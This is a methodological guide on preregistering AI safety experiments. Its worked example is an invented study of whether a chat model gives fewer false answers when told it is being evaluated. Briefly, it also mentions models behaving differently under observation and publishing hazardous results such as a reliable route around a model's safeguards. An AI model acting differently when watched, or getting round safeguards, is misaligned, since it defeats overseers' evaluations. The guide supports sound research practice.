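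### Arbitrary plans and weak theories

A plan for the invented study would pick one of at least 8,640 specifications, and another researcher might reasonably pick a different one. Vaccaro accepts that no single specification can show that a finding holds generally. But the text-labelling study by Baumann and colleagues suggests that an arbitrary choice does far less harm if it is made before the results are known than after.

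A researcher who wants a more general result can register several specifications and a rule for combining them, such as taking the average effect or the worst case. Testing all five wordings of the notice on the same 300 questions would take 3,600 calls and cost $36. The researcher could then make a claim about notices of this kind instead of about one sentence.

Preregistration can do little for a study that asks the wrong question. Hofman and colleagues report the criticism by Szollosi and colleagues that preregistration is often irrelevant to the larger problem of weak theory, and they agree that a researcher can register a measure that poorly reflects what matters. Søgaard and colleagues trace preregistration as we know it to parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims, where Martin Johnson introduced it at a new journal in 1974. Registering a plan can help researchers test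 telepathy more honestly, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect that telepathy exists.

The invented study has a gap of this kind. If the notice reduces false answers, it may do so because the model treats the conversation as a test, or because the notice works as a request to be careful. Registration cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researcher could do so by adding a third condition, asking the model to be careful without mentioning evaluation.

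Critics also question the line between confirmatory and exploratory work. According to Hofman and colleagues, Devezer and colleagues hold that already knowing the data harms an inference in some cases but not in others. This is a good argument against treating exploratory results as worthless, but it doesn't help a lone researcher much, because a reader can't tell which case applies without knowing what the researcher had seen and when.

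### Hazardous results and unpublished failures

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post written during a training programme for AI safety researchers, Aaron Scher discusses several problems that safety research raises and psychology mostly doesn't. Scher considers a shared registry, ideally linked to a journal that guaranteed to publish the results, whatever they were. Researchers could avoid repeating one another's failures that would otherwise go unreported, and AI systems that do research might learn from thousands of small negative results that no human has time to read.

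Some results are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Scher argues that registering a study should not oblige anyone to publish such a result, but that silence after a registration could itself reveal too much. Leaving hazardous studies out of the registry also carries a risk, because a novice could infer from the gaps which directions others had avoided. Scher suspects that this last argument is too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

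A researcher acting alone can avoid most of this by keeping the plan private, which both AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework allow, as Hofman and colleagues mention. Privacy also prevents a laboratory with more resources from seeing the plan and using it to finish the study first, a fear that Socart raises and that independent researchers have good reason to share. But someone who holds several private plans can reveal only the one that worked.

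Scher also thinks that writing up null results may not be worth the effort, especially in a venue that respected researchers don't read. Readers learn almost nothing from a failed attempt unless they believe the researcher was competent, which is a serious problem for someone without a reputation. A registered plan helps a little, because readers can see what the researcher considered a fair test before it failed. It also shortens the write-up, since a link to the plan, a table of results and the raw outputs would be enough for most null results.

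Overall, Scher thought the database did not seem a very good idea, and that small grants for writing up negative results might achieve some of the same benefits more cheaply. But a new database would need reviewers and support from much of the field, whereas one person can post a plan to an existing registry without either.

### Choosing the claims

The best approach for most studies is to explore first and register later. During exploration, the researcher can change or test anything, as long as they record what they tried. They then write one sentence stating the conclusion they want readers to accept. For each finding, they ask whether that conclusion would still hold if the finding were false. If it would not, they register the finding as a claim.

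A study should usually have only one or two claims that are essential to its conclusion. Each claim needs its own measure and its own rule for what counts as success, and two independent tests at the 5% level already have an almost 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If the conclusion needs both claims to hold, this isn't a problem, because a single false alarm isn't enough to support it. If either claim would be enough, the researcher should use a stricter threshold, such as 2.5% for each. Someone who finds five essential claims has probably drawn too broad a conclusion or is planning several studies at once.

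Suppose the researcher in the invented study has tried six wordings of the notice on the first 300 questions. With the best wording, false answers fell from 30% to 20%. The researcher concludes that this model gives fewer false answers when told it is under evaluation.

| Finding from the exploration | If the finding is false | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The notice lowers the rate of false answers | The conclusion fails | Register |
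| The rate also falls among questions that the model answers both times | The model may only be declining more questions | Register |
| The drop is largest for medical questions | The conclusion stands | Report as exploratory |
| Answers are shorter with the notice | The conclusion stands | Report as exploratory |
| The other five wordings had weaker effects | The conclusion stands | Report as exploratory, with all six results |

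Registered claims need to be tested on data that played no part in suggesting them. New questions are enough for a claim about one version of one model, but a claim about chat models in general needs a model that the researcher did not use during exploration. Thomas and colleagues go further and run the registered test on the first eligible model released after registration. The wait can be short, since six eligible models came out within about three months of their registration.

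To see whether this works, they produced false results on purpose. They ran eleven combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models in two tasks with no true effect. One was the peer-review task, and the other was to say on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. When a combination gave a false result on one model, it didn't give one on the next model about 73% of the time in both tasks. In the preregistered part, six of the seven combinations that had given a false result on the previous model didn't give one on the new model.

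Some of these failures probably have little to do with differences between models. In the calorie task, the true answer was "the second day" about half the time, and Thomas and colleagues counted a combination as successful if the model gave that answer at least 53% of the time. A model that guessed at random on 100 cases would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and about 69% of those successes would fail on the next attempt. Testing the same model on new cases might therefore have revealed the failures in that task nearly as well as testing a different model. It would not have worked as well where a prompt reliably misleads one model but not another.

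The invented study makes a claim about one model, so the researcher can write new questions to test it. Three hundred may not be enough, because the researcher chose the best of six wordings, and the best of several noisy results usually overstates the true effect. If the true drop is ten points, an unpaired test with 300 questions would detect it about 80% of the time. If the drop is only five points, the chance falls to about 28%, and the researcher would need around 1,250 questions to bring it back to 80%. The calls for 1,250 questions would cost $50, so a proper test is affordable because of the same low prices that make p-hacking easy. Most of the effort would go into writing and checking the questions.

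### When registration is not worth the effort

A claim that something can happen needs only one good example. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model reveal a password, it doesn't matter that 500 other prompts failed, as long as other people can repeat the one that worked. Registration matters when the researcher says how often this happens, or that it doesn't happen. Søgaard and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in NLP, where one success can show that a technique sometimes helps, but showing that it never helps would mean trying every version of it. A registered null result in a safety study similarly applies only to the conditions the researcher tested.

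Registration also adds little on a standard benchmark, where someone else has already fixed the task. It is premature if the researcher cannot yet say which result would count against the claim, and more exploration will then help more than a vague plan. If there is no fresh data to collect, for example because the claim concerns only a model that the provider has withdrawn, the honest course is to report everything as exploratory.

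Many other studies need only a short plan. *preregister everything* (2016), a post on a blog about language learning, says that some plans need only state the sample size and who will be excluded, while others need the full statistical model. The post also recommends keeping a standing list of default practices, which the blogger's laboratory does on a private wiki. A lone researcher could keep a similar list for retries, refusals and parsing, but should attach a copy to every plan, because nobody else can tell whether a private list has changed since the study began.

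## Writing a plan that leaves no choices open

A plan is finished when two strangers who apply it to the same file of results must reach the same verdict. Several of the doctoral students who tried the form by Hofman and colleagues left choices open without noticing, which would have let them choose after the results were in. One considered registering both the mean and the mode as ways to fill in missing values. Some named a metric but didn't say whether they would report it for each class or averaged over classes. Another planned to split a rating scale into two groups and needed a reminder to specify the cutoff.

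### Choosing a template

The shortest template in common use is the AsPredicted form. Its eight questions cover existing data, the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the conditions, the analyses, exclusions, sample size and anything else. The form was written for experiments on people, so it has no field for temperature settings or refusals. Thomas and colleagues kept the eight fields and listed what a language model study should put in each. Vaccaro designed a longer template for experiments on AI agents. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) provides separate lists of questions for different kinds of language research. Hofman and colleagues wrote their form for people who train predictive models.

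| Template | Best suited to | Main additions | Gaps for a safety experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Studies in which a model labels or judges fixed items | Valid and invalid outputs, full settings, when to give up on a model | Judge model, pilot history |
| Vaccaro | Experiments on how models or agents behave | Judge model, refusals, pilot history, staged designs | Takes longer to fill in |
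| van Miltenburg and colleagues | Reproductions, error analyses, scoring by people | What counts as a successful reproduction, training of human judges | Prompts, refusals |
| Hofman and colleagues | Training a classifier and testing it on held-out data | One form before training, another before testing | Prompts, judge model |

The eight-field form from Thomas and colleagues suits the invented study best, with Vaccaro's items on the judge and the pilot added under "Other". A researcher training a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to detect lies would do better with Hofman and colleagues' form. That form commits the researcher to an outcome, a data split and a metric before training, and to the finished classifier before anyone opens the test set.

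Many researchers will find the question about existing data hard to answer. The version on the Open Science Framework, *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, discourages answering "yes", but a researcher who has run a pilot has already collected some data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues separate datasets, model outputs and human judgements, and consider it fine to register when the dataset exists but the outputs do not. The researcher in the invented study can therefore answer that no model has yet received the new questions, and describe the pilot elsewhere in the form.

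### The hypothesis

A vague version of the hypothesis would be:

> Telling a language model that it is being evaluated makes it more truthful.

A binding version would be:

> Adding the sentence in notice.txt to the system prompt makes examplechat-2026-09-14 give false answers to fewer of the 700 questions in questions.csv. The judge model named in judge.txt scores the answers, using the prompt in that file. The hypothesis is supported only if there are fewer false answers with the notice and an exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.05 or less.

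With the vague version, the researcher could claim success if any model gave fewer false answers under any wording, or if it hedged more, refused more or cited more sources. The binding version can fail, and because it states a direction, the researcher can't present a rise in false answers as the predicted "effect of evaluation".

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) present a plan of this kind in *Qistas*, for testing how evenly language models treat social groups in Iraq. One of their hypotheses is that a model refuses a request in Iraqi Arabic more often than the same request in standard Arabic. They name the test and its direction, and they restrict the claim to each model tested. They also planned to compare the quality of the models' answers, but had not yet written the scoring guide, so they refused to register a hypothesis "whose instrument is unwritten". A lone researcher who has not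 settled on a judge prompt should likewise leave out any hypothesis that depends on it.

### Model, prompts and settings

The plan should give the model's full identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the planned access dates. For a downloaded model, Vaccaro's template requires the hash of the model file and any quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). The hardware is also worth recording. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) reran a small model on a second type of graphics card and found that 58% of its outputs changed, although the verdicts did not.

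A chat website is a poor place to run a registered study because it hides the exact model version and settings, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns. The site may also carry over information from earlier conversations, and the reporting checklist *guide llm* has an item on this.

Even a dated model version can change or disappear during a study. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes a policy for this, with criteria for when to pause and when to rescore everything. The researcher can reduce the risk by collecting all the answers within two days and sending the calls for both conditions in random order. An unannounced update halfway through would then affect both conditions about equally.

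The plan should include every prompt word for word, including the system prompt and any examples. Many experiments build prompts from a template with blanks, so the plan needs both the template and the file that fills the blanks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites Sclar and colleagues' finding that a prompt format that suits one model may not suit another. A researcher who wants to rank models should therefore register several formats and a rule for averaging the results across them.

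The plan also needs the decoding settings, including any limit on reasoning. Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to remove noise, but this can change what is being measured. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the study is about the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between one third and 1 across questions, so its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, and its average score rises to 75%.

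Length limits alone can produce an effect. Xu and Chen examined an automated search for better prompts and settings that seemed to have greatly improved a small model. The starting settings left little room for reasoning and produced no readable answers in a corrected re-evaluation of 556 items. The improvement came from items whose answers the scorer could now read.

### Judge, refusals and failed calls

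If a plan says only that "a language model will score the answers", the researcher can still choose the judge's version, instructions and settings, and the program that reads its output. Small differences in the instructions can reverse a score. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) prints its full judge prompt, which counts any reply with some substantive harmful content as compliance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into four categories and then counts partial refusals as refusals. A reply that declines most of a harmful request but answers a little of it could therefore count as compliance in the first study and refusal in the second. Either rule is reasonable if the researcher chooses it in advance.

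Judge models can also refuse to grade a response. In an early trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. A researcher whose plan has no rule for missing judgements would have to invent one while looking at the results.

Thomas and colleagues give a good example of how to handle failed outputs. They defined an output as invalid if it contained no permitted label, more than one label, or the wrong number of labels for a batch. They reran each invalid output once with the same settings and dropped it if it failed again. If more than half of a model's outputs were invalid, they dropped the model's results. They needed this rule because one of their 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave no usable results in any configuration. But a 50% limit is too generous for most safety studies, since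 the questions that produce invalid outputs are unlikely to be a random sample.

Refusals need a separate rule, because resending them until the model complies would remove the behaviour under study from the data. In Alseelawi and Aljumaily's plan, a request that the provider consistently blocks counts as a refusal and is not rerun. A response that was cut off counts as an answer only if it already contained something substantive.

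### From scores to a verdict

The safest rule for exclusions is to check every question before locking the plan and not drop any afterwards because of their content. Alseelawi and Aljumaily reviewed 25 sets of draft test items and found that 24 needed correction. Three of the prompts told the model to do what the test was supposed to measure, for example to describe both groups "with the same depth and style".

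The primary measure should be a single number with a formula, and the plan should include the value that number would take if there were no effect. This value is easy to get wrong. One of Alseelawi and Aljumaily's tests describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, when the text does not say. The model can pick either person or answer that nobody can tell. Alseelawi and Aljumaily count only the answers that pick a person, and compare the stereotyped share of those with one half. Counting all the answers and comparing the stereotyped share with one third, because there are three options, would be misleading. A model that always picked a person at random would choose the stereotyped one half the time, so it would look prejudiced when its error was picking anyone at all.

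The test should fit the design, so the researcher in the invented study uses an exact McNemar test for the paired answers, which counts only the questions on which the verdict changed. If the notice had no effect, a change from false to not false would be as likely as the reverse, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as extreme as the one observed. Because the hypothesis has a direction, the researcher could register a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer questions. A two-sided test is stricter and can also detect an effect in the opposite direction.

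A decision rule states in advance which conclusion each possible result will support. Without one, a researcher who gets p = 0.08 can call the result "suggestive" if they like it and "null" if they don't. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) fixed its margin before computing the results and stated in advance that a null result would be more publishable, which is a good defence against wishful reading. A null verdict also needs its own threshold, because a small study can miss a large effect. In the invented study, the researcher will rule out a drop of five points or more only if the 95% confidence interval, the range of drops reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely below five points.

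The researcher registered a second claim, that the rate falls among questions the model answers both times. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Result | Registered verdict |
|---|---|
| Over 5% of questions lack a verdict, or the judge disagrees with over 10 of 100 labels that the researcher assigned without seeing the condition | Uninterpretable |
| Significantly fewer false answers with the notice, on all questions and on those answered both times | Supported |
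| Significantly fewer on all questions, but not on those answered both times | Fewer false answers, perhaps only through refusals |
| Significantly more false answers on all questions | Opposite effect |
| No significant difference on all questions, and the interval lies below a five-point drop | No drop of five points or more |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

Alseelawi and Aljumaily run the whole experiment twice and count a hypothesis as supported only if the test is significant both times. This guards against random variation in the model's answers, but not against an unrepresentative set of questions, because both runs use the same questions.

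The stopping rule for the invented study is to ask every question and then analyze the results once. A researcher who also wants to analyze the results halfway through can register both analyses and use a significance threshold of about 2.9% for each, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

The plan should also list the robustness checks and state whether each one can change the verdict. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers name every model, prompt variant and setting they plan to try, and report all the results. In the invented study, no check can change the verdict, so a failed test would still count as failed if a second judge gave a favourable result.

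### Disclosing the pilot

A pilot is legitimate, but it changes how much a reader should expect from the registered prompt. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to report how many prompts they went through, which models they tested and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. "We conducted pilot testing" would cover both a quick check for bugs and a search through 200 prompts. The invented study could disclose its pilot like this:

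> The researcher tried six wordings of the notice on one version of one model, with 300 questions and one answer per question in each condition. The rate of false answers was 30% without a notice and 20%, 24%, 26%, 27%, 28% and 29% with the six wordings. The registered wording gave 20%. With that wording, 45 answers changed from false to not false and 15 changed the other way. The researcher also tried two judge prompts and dropped one that marked correct but incomplete answers as false. No model has received the 700 new questions.

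This shows readers that the ten-point drop was the best of six results and is probably an overestimate. These numbers are easy to report if the program that calls the model has logged every call from the first day, but very hard to reconstruct without that log. Xu and Chen also kept an exposure log, a record of which results they had seen and when.

A precise list lets others catch small discrepancies. Thomas and colleagues named their pilot models in their registration. Their paper includes one more, GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before they registered, and they note in a footnote that it was not on the list.

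### How many questions to ask

Vague entries such as "about 300 questions" or "until the result is clear" allow a researcher to stop when the results happen to look favorable. A better plan gives the exact number of questions and the calculation behind it.

Suppose that the two conditions are independent, with n questions each. A score that is either false or not false, with probability p of being false, has a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.21 at a rate of 30% and 0.16 at 20%. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard error of √(0.37/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that point 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. A true difference of 0.10 must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.37/n), which gives

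n = 2.80² × 0.37 / 0.10² ≈ 290 questions per condition.

Asking the same questions in both conditions reduces this number. Some questions are hard with or without the notice, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. Miller's general formula has the same form but replaces 0.37 with the variance of the difference on a single question. In the pilot, 15% of questions changed from false to not false and 5% changed the other way, so this variance is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the required number falls to about 150.

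Alseelawi and Aljumaily reach a consistent result for the exact McNemar test. They calculate that about 30 changed verdicts are enough to detect a three-to-one split, and 20% of 150 questions is 30. They also point out that the researcher does not control how many verdicts will change. They increased one of their tests from 30 pairs to 50 after calculating that, with 30 pairs and nine changes, it could reliably detect only a split of about 91% to 9%.

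At temperature 1, the model may answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers reduces this part of the noise. Suppose that 0.16 of the 0.19 variance comes from this randomness and 0.03 from real differences in how questions respond to the notice. With three answers per question in each condition, the variance falls to 0.03 + 0.16/3, or about 0.083, and 65 questions are enough. The researcher writes fewer questions, but the total number of answers rises from 300 to about 390. The three answers must count as one averaged score, because counting them as separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is. The McNemar test would no longer apply, so the researcher would need a paired test on the averages.

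Rewordings of one question cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats a question and all its paraphrases as one unit. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The software library *evalci* (2026) can account for such groups and estimate the required sample size by simulation.

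Miller also suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference requires 969. That example contains an arithmetic error, and the formula gives about 730 under the stated assumptions. Researchers should calculate the number of questions they need from their own pilot data instead of borrowing a round number.

The researcher in the invented study doesn't trust the ten-point drop and plans for a drop of five. If 20% of verdicts still change, the formula gives about 620 questions. The researcher registers 700 to allow for some missing answers and for the exact test's slightly lower power. With one answer per condition and one judgement per answer, the study takes 2,800 calls and costs $28. If the notice has no effect, the study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point drop.

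The rest of the plan fits in a table.

| Field | Entry for the invented study | What a vague entry would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model | examplechat-2026-09-14, through the API, within two days of the first call | Trying several versions |
| Prompts | Full text in system.txt and notice.txt | Rewording the notice |
| Settings | Temperature 1, at most 1,000 tokens, no memory or tools | Rerunning with other settings |
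| Judge | Named version, temperature 0, prompt in judge.txt; the first word of the reply must be "false", "not-false" or "refused" | Switching judges or parsing rules |
| Failed calls | Resend once, to the model or the judge; if it fails again, drop the question from both conditions | Resending until the answer suits |
| Refusals | Never resend; count as not false in the main test | Choosing the rule that shows an effect |
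| Exclusions | None, apart from failed calls | Dropping inconvenient questions |
| Primary measure | False answers divided by questions, without the notice minus with it | Switching to accuracy or hedging |
| Test | Exact McNemar, two-sided, 5% level | Choosing the test with the lower p-value |
| Sample and stopping | 700 questions, one answer per condition, one analysis | Stopping early or adding questions |
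| Robustness checks | A second judge, and the wording that gave 24% in the pilot | Reporting only the checks that agree |

### Staged plans

Sometimes a researcher can't settle every choice at the start. The new questions might be so easy that the model hardly ever gives a false answer, which would leave the rate of false answers little room to fall. Vaccaro proposes registering the first stage together with explicit rules for the next. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switches to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%.

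The invented study could begin by asking the model 100 of the new questions without the notice. If the model gives false answers to fewer than 10%, the researcher replaces all 700 questions with a harder set that is already in the plan. This stage can't reveal whether the notice works, so the researcher can't use it to steer the result. But the researcher must collect new baseline answers afterwards. If they instead kept only the questions the model got wrong and reused those wrong answers as the baseline, the model would get some of them right the second time by chance, and the notice would appear to work even if it did nothing.

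Another option is to register each stage separately, just before its data arrive. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) did this on four dates in November 2026 and includes a table of the tests fixed on each date. This is more flexible than a set of if-then rules but gives less protection, because the researcher chooses each new test after seeing the earlier results. Readers can still treat each test as confirmatory for its own data, but they should also count the total number of tests.

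### The plan as code

Even careful prose leaves room for interpretation, so it is best to write the analysis script before collecting the data and include it in the plan. The script reads a file of results, applies the rules for missing answers and refusals, runs both tests and prints one of the six verdicts. Alseelawi and Aljumaily built some of their rules into their software this way. For example, if a subgroup has fewer than 25 pairs, the program labels it "insufficient sample", so nobody has to decide while writing the paper whether the subgroup is large enough.

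The researcher should run the script on simulated data before locking the plan. A first batch of 1,000 simulated files, in which the notice has no effect, should produce the verdict "supported" in no more than about 2.5% of cases, because half of the 5% false alarms go in the wrong direction. A second batch, with a true drop of five points, should produce that verdict in about 80% of cases. If the rate is lower, perhaps because the verdict requires two tests to succeed, the researcher can still add questions. A third batch should contain damaged files, with empty answers, duplicate rows, judge refusals and replies such as "This is not false". Mistakes are easier to correct at this stage, because anyone who fixes a parsing bug after seeing the results has to explain why the fix wasn't a way of improving them.

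Code can also carry out steps that a person might forget. Xu and Chen's fourth study required them to record hashes of the final prompts before the first model call of one phase. They missed this step and reported all the results of that study as descriptive. A script that blocks calls to the model until the hashes exist would have prevented this.

Even with a script, the researcher still needs a written plan. The script shows which number the researcher will compute, but not why that number measures truthfulness or what the researcher will conclude about other models. It omits the pilot and any settings left at the provider's default, which the provider can change. It may also behave differently with a newer version of a software package, so the plan should list the package versions. Most importantly, the script will accept any results file in the right format, including one picked as the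 best of five runs. The plan therefore has to state that there will be only one run, and how the researcher will record any amendment if something breaks.

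## Having the plan reviewed before there are results

Simulated data can show that an analysis script works, but not that the experiment answers the question, so the researcher needs someone else to read the plan while it can still be changed. The most formal way to arrange this is a registered report, a paper that reviewers assess and an editor accepts before the results exist. PCI Registered Reports, a free service that reviews such papers outside any journal, publishes detailed rules for the process.

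At the first stage, the researcher submits a full introduction, methods section and analysis plan. Reviewers judge whether the study can answer its question, any hypotheses are plausible, the methods are sound, and the plan is detailed enough to prevent undisclosed choices later. They ignore the importance and novelty of the question, and the researcher can submit anonymously at this stage, so having no reputation is less of a disadvantage.

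When the plan is good enough, the editor grants in-principle acceptance. This is a commitment to accept the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the plan and the data support the conclusions. PCI Registered Reports then registers the approved plan on the Open Science Framework, where it can stay private for up to four years.

The researcher runs the study only after the plan has passed review. Anyone who needs to change the procedure, for example after a technical fault, must ask the editor before data collection ends. The editor can approve a small change, but a plan with a larger change must go back to the first stage.

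At the second stage, reviewers compare the finished paper with the approved plan. The introduction and hypotheses must be unchanged, apart from tense and corrected errors. The researcher must report every registered analysis except any that everyone agrees was badly flawed. New analyses must go under a separate heading. Reviewers can reject a paper if it departs from the plan or fails a crucial quality check, but not because its results are dull or inconclusive.

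### What a reviewer can catch

A registry will timestamp a vague plan that a first-stage reviewer would send back. In an abstract for the Royal Society's *The promises and pitfalls of preregistration* (2024), the economist Abel Brodeur reports on randomised trials from 15 leading economics journals. Many registrations had no analysis plan, or one with too little detail to constrain the analysis. Registration alone had no visible effect on p-hacking, but trials with an analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking. Both findings are only correlations.

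Review also helps null results get published, because the editor accepts the paper before anyone knows whether the hypothesis failed. If a researcher withdraws after acceptance, PCI Registered Reports publishes the plan and the reason for the withdrawal, so the researcher cannot hide the study.

For a lone researcher, the main benefit of review is probably that someone else may notice a flaw in the design. The plan for the invented study is precise enough for two strangers to reach the same verdict, but that verdict could still be wrong if the design is flawed.

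The researcher registered a second claim, that false answers become rarer among questions the model answers both with and without the notice. This was meant to check that the notice does more than make the model decline questions, but the claim can pass even when declining is the only effect. Suppose every question has a 30% chance of a false answer without the notice, and the notice makes the model decline half the time when it would otherwise have answered falsely. Of 700 responses with the notice, about 105 are false answers, 105 are refusals and 490 are "not false" answers. Among the 595 questions answered both times, the rate of false answers is about 30% without the notice and 18% with it. The registered verdict would be "supported", although the model only declines more often. A better test would count the "not false" answers, which stay at 490 in this case and would rise if the model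 replaced false answers with true ones.

The check on the judge is also too weak. The researcher will call the results uninterpretable if the judge disagrees with more than 10 of 100 human labels. But suppose the notice makes the model hedge, and the judge misses hedged falsehoods in an extra 5% of cases in that condition alone. The result would be a spurious five-point drop, yet if the 100 labels are split equally between the conditions, the error would cause only two or three disagreements. A reviewer could ask the researcher to label both answers to every question whose verdict changed (about 140 questions) and a sample of the rest, without seeing the condition, and then to repeat the test with the corrected verdicts.

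For studies that test hypotheses, PCI Registered Reports requires a table with a column for the theory that the results could show to be wrong. The researcher in the invented study would struggle to fill in that column without the third condition, in which the model is only asked to be careful. It would add 1,400 calls and cost $14. However, the results with the notice and with the request may differ from each other by less than either differs from the results with no sentence, and detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take about 2,500 questions. The researcher could instead keep the design and claim less.

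A reviewer would also want a positive control, a condition in which an effect should appear if the method works. The service's example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth. In the invented study, the researcher could ask the model 100 questions, each with a passage containing the answer. If false answers didn't become much rarer, something would be wrong with the questions, the judge or the code. The control would cost $2.

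Finally, reviewers would object to the five-point drop. The researcher chose it mainly out of distrust for the pilot, but reviewers expect a reason why an effect of that size matters. Some journals also want a higher chance of detecting it, and raising that chance from 80% to 90% would increase the required number of questions from about 620 to 830.

### Whether reviewed plans lead to different results

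*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers' skill at picking true hypotheses can't explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only about 90% of the papers would have reported support. With the same chance of detection, 44% would mean that a little under half of the hypotheses were true, which is plausible.

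It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the format. Researchers may choose registered reports for risky hypotheses, because a null result won't prevent publication. They may also use them to repeat findings they already doubt. Both explanations are plausible. In the large replication project by Tyner and colleagues, only about half of the psychology papers replicated, so a set of registered reports consisting entirely of replications might well have had a positive-result rate near 44%. But that would itself suggest that the original papers had reported too many positive results. Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias (the tendency to publish positive results and leave out null ones), fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain part of the gap.

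In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again had fewer supported hypotheses, and their authors shared data and materials more often. The two groups of authors differed little in seniority and the other characteristics O'Mahony measured, which is weak evidence against the idea that the format simply attracts a different sort of researcher. O'Mahony also examined 12 papers of each kind more closely and saw signs of HARKing only in the ordinary ones, but that sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

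Matching papers doesn't rule out the risky-hypothesis explanation, because the person who picks the format also picks the hypothesis. O'Mahony therefore says that further research is needed to establish cause. In the thesis, papers with more positive findings had more citations in both formats, so a null result may be published and still go largely unread.

### Why machine learning has so few registered reports

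Machine learning researchers tried the format at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The organisers complained in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* that the field rewards people for beating the best score on a benchmark, so researchers leave out their negative results and other groups waste time repeating them. For the 2020 workshop, reviewers assessed proposals before the authors ran the experiments. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues published 23 of the completed papers in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Many were about computer vision or video, and the two closest to safety were about robustness.

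*The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues) describes a second NeurIPS edition in 2021, held after "a number of requests" for a repeat. According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, researchers submitted five-page proposals by 19 September and received decisions on 22 October. The organisers accepted ten. The authors had until the following spring to submit their results, and reviewers then checked that they had made a good-faith attempt to run the planned experiments, a looser standard than that of PCI Registered Reports. One of the ten proposals became *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022), published in a second volume of results.

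The workshops showed that machine learning reviewers can assess a short plan in about five weeks, but the idea was slow to spread. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting on experiments in information access, still recommends only that conferences and journals pilot two-stage review. It mainly proposes that reviewers judge finished studies without seeing the results. It warns that researchers with successful results might see such a track as a place for failed experiments, and advises organisers to make it prestigious from the start.

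Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, found that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered registered reports, though 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. At the time, more than 250 journals offered the format, few of them in computer science. Gundersen accepts that it doesn't suit theory or exploration, and that an extra round of review is a handicap when researchers are racing to publish a new idea. The format is even harder to use at conferences, because most have one deadline a year and one round of review.

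Gundersen then considers several reasons why AI might not need registered reports and rejects them all. Most AI research is experimental rather than theoretical, since an earlier survey had classed 81% of papers at top conferences as experimental. The research is also not rigorous enough already, because other researchers had failed to reproduce many results on recommender systems and had found that many results in deep reinforcement learning could not be trusted. Despite the title, Gundersen finds no case against registered reports and suggests that someone submit the first one in AI, but asks where they could send it. The NeurIPS workshop had accepted proposals a few months earlier, but Gundersen had looked mainly at journals.

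Speed is the strongest of these objections for safety research. The restriction to hypothesis tests matters less now because PCI Registered Reports also accepts plans that only estimate a quantity.

### Where an independent researcher can go

There are now several answers to Gundersen's question. PCI Registered Reports covers all quantitative and qualitative research, so an experiment on a language model is eligible in principle. It may be harder to find an editor and reviewers who understand the experiment. The service does take plans from fields that are new to it. In July 2024 it accepted its first plan from nanotechnology for the life sciences, nearly eight months after submission. After the second stage, the researcher can leave the paper on a preprint server or take it to one of the journals that accept the service's decisions without further review. Some of these journals charge a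 fee.

A researcher can also submit a plan directly to a journal. *Nature* opened registered reports to all its disciplines in June 2026 and now considers comparisons of methods as well as hypothesis tests (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026). But its editors must find the question important. For its first completed registered report, a team altered the social media feeds of 2,000 people for eight weeks (Research Information, *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*). A $28 experiment on one chat model would have little chance there. *Scientific Reports* accepts the format in every discipline it covers, and *F1000Research* combines it with open review after publication (*Registered Reports*).

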